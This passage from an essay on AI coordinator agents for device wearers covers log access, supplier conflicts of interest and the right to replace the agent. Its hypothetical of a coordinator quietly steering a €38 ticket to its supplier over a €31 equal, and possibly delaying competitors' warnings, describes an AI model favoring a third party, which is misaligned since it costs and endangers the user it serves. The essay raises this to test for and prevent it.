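She also needs access to the logs. The EU's Data Act lets people obtain much of the data their connected products generate, but it may not cover conclusions the software draws from that data. The suit's "level ground" label, one of the most important log entries in this case, could be such a conclusion. A buyer would be wise to have the contract guarantee access to it.

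### When the coordinator's supplier has something to sell

A company that supplies the coordinator may also sell some of the services the coordinator chooses between. Suppose the coordinator buys the woman a €38 train ticket from its supplier's booking service, although another service offers the same seat for €31. The purchase is within the €40 limit in her mandate, and she pays €7 too much without noticing.

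An assessor can test whether the coordinator favors its supplier's services by giving it pairs of identical offers and swapping the names of the services. If it picks an offer 70 times out of 100 under its supplier's name and 50 times under a competitor's, the name alone raises the offer's chance of being picked by 20 percentage points. The same test works for messages, where favoritism matters more because delaying a warning from a competitor's exosuit does more harm than overcharging for a ticket.

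The fall creates another conflict, because the coordinator's supplier is a possible defendant and also holds some of the evidence. Each device should therefore keep its own log, and the wearer should be able to save copies that no supplier can alter.

### Should she be able to choose another agent?

Some products already let wearers choose their AI assistant. Yanko Design's *Rokid's Smart Glasses Let You Pick Your AI* describes glasses, priced from $299, whose wearers can switch between Gemini, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen. However, Rokid still decides which assistants are on the list, and changing the model that answers questions doesn't necessarily change the software that decides which service gets the task.

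In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) examine a similar dispute over online accounts. They ask who should decide whether a person's chosen agent may do things in her account that she may already do by hand. They compare control by the platform, control by the user and a system of certification.

If the platform can refuse any agent, it can wait until users and agent developers have invested in making an agent work and then shut it out or demand a share of the gains. People who expect this will invest less. If the user decides which agents to admit, this problem shrinks, but the agent's developer doesn't bear all the harm from a security failure or a privacy leak and may spend too little on preventing them. Under certification, the platform has to admit an agent that meets verifiable requirements, such as explicit permission, revocability and an audit trail, and may refuse one that doesn't.

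Zhang and Xu favour certification as a compromise. They base their argument on an economic model with illustrative simulations, not on data from real disputes. It also concerns agents in online accounts, where a fault can't make anyone fall, so applying it to worn devices is an inference.

The case for a right to replace the agent is stronger for a wearer than for an ordinary account holder, because she may depend on the device every day and replacing an exosuit over a bad coordinator would be expensive. If the supplier closes its servers, this right could keep the rest of her equipment useful. The possibility of her leaving also gives the supplier a reason to treat competitors' services fairly.

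Adding a new agent may create a combination that nobody has tested. A suit's maker can reasonably object to being liable when the suit takes instructions from software the maker has never seen. But suppliers can also use safety as an excuse to exclude competitors, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether a claimed risk is real. Certification helps only if the requirements are public and established companies can't write them to suit themselves. Even then, small developers may not be able to afford the tests.

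For messages, travel and shopping, she should be able to replace the agent freely, within the limits of her mandate. For anything that moves her body or changes a dose, the replacement should first have to pass tests with the type of device it would control, much as the FDA requires of dosing controllers. Zhang and Xu would never give the agent more power than its user has, as under a mandate, so it could not raise the suit's maximum pull without her physiotherapist's approval.
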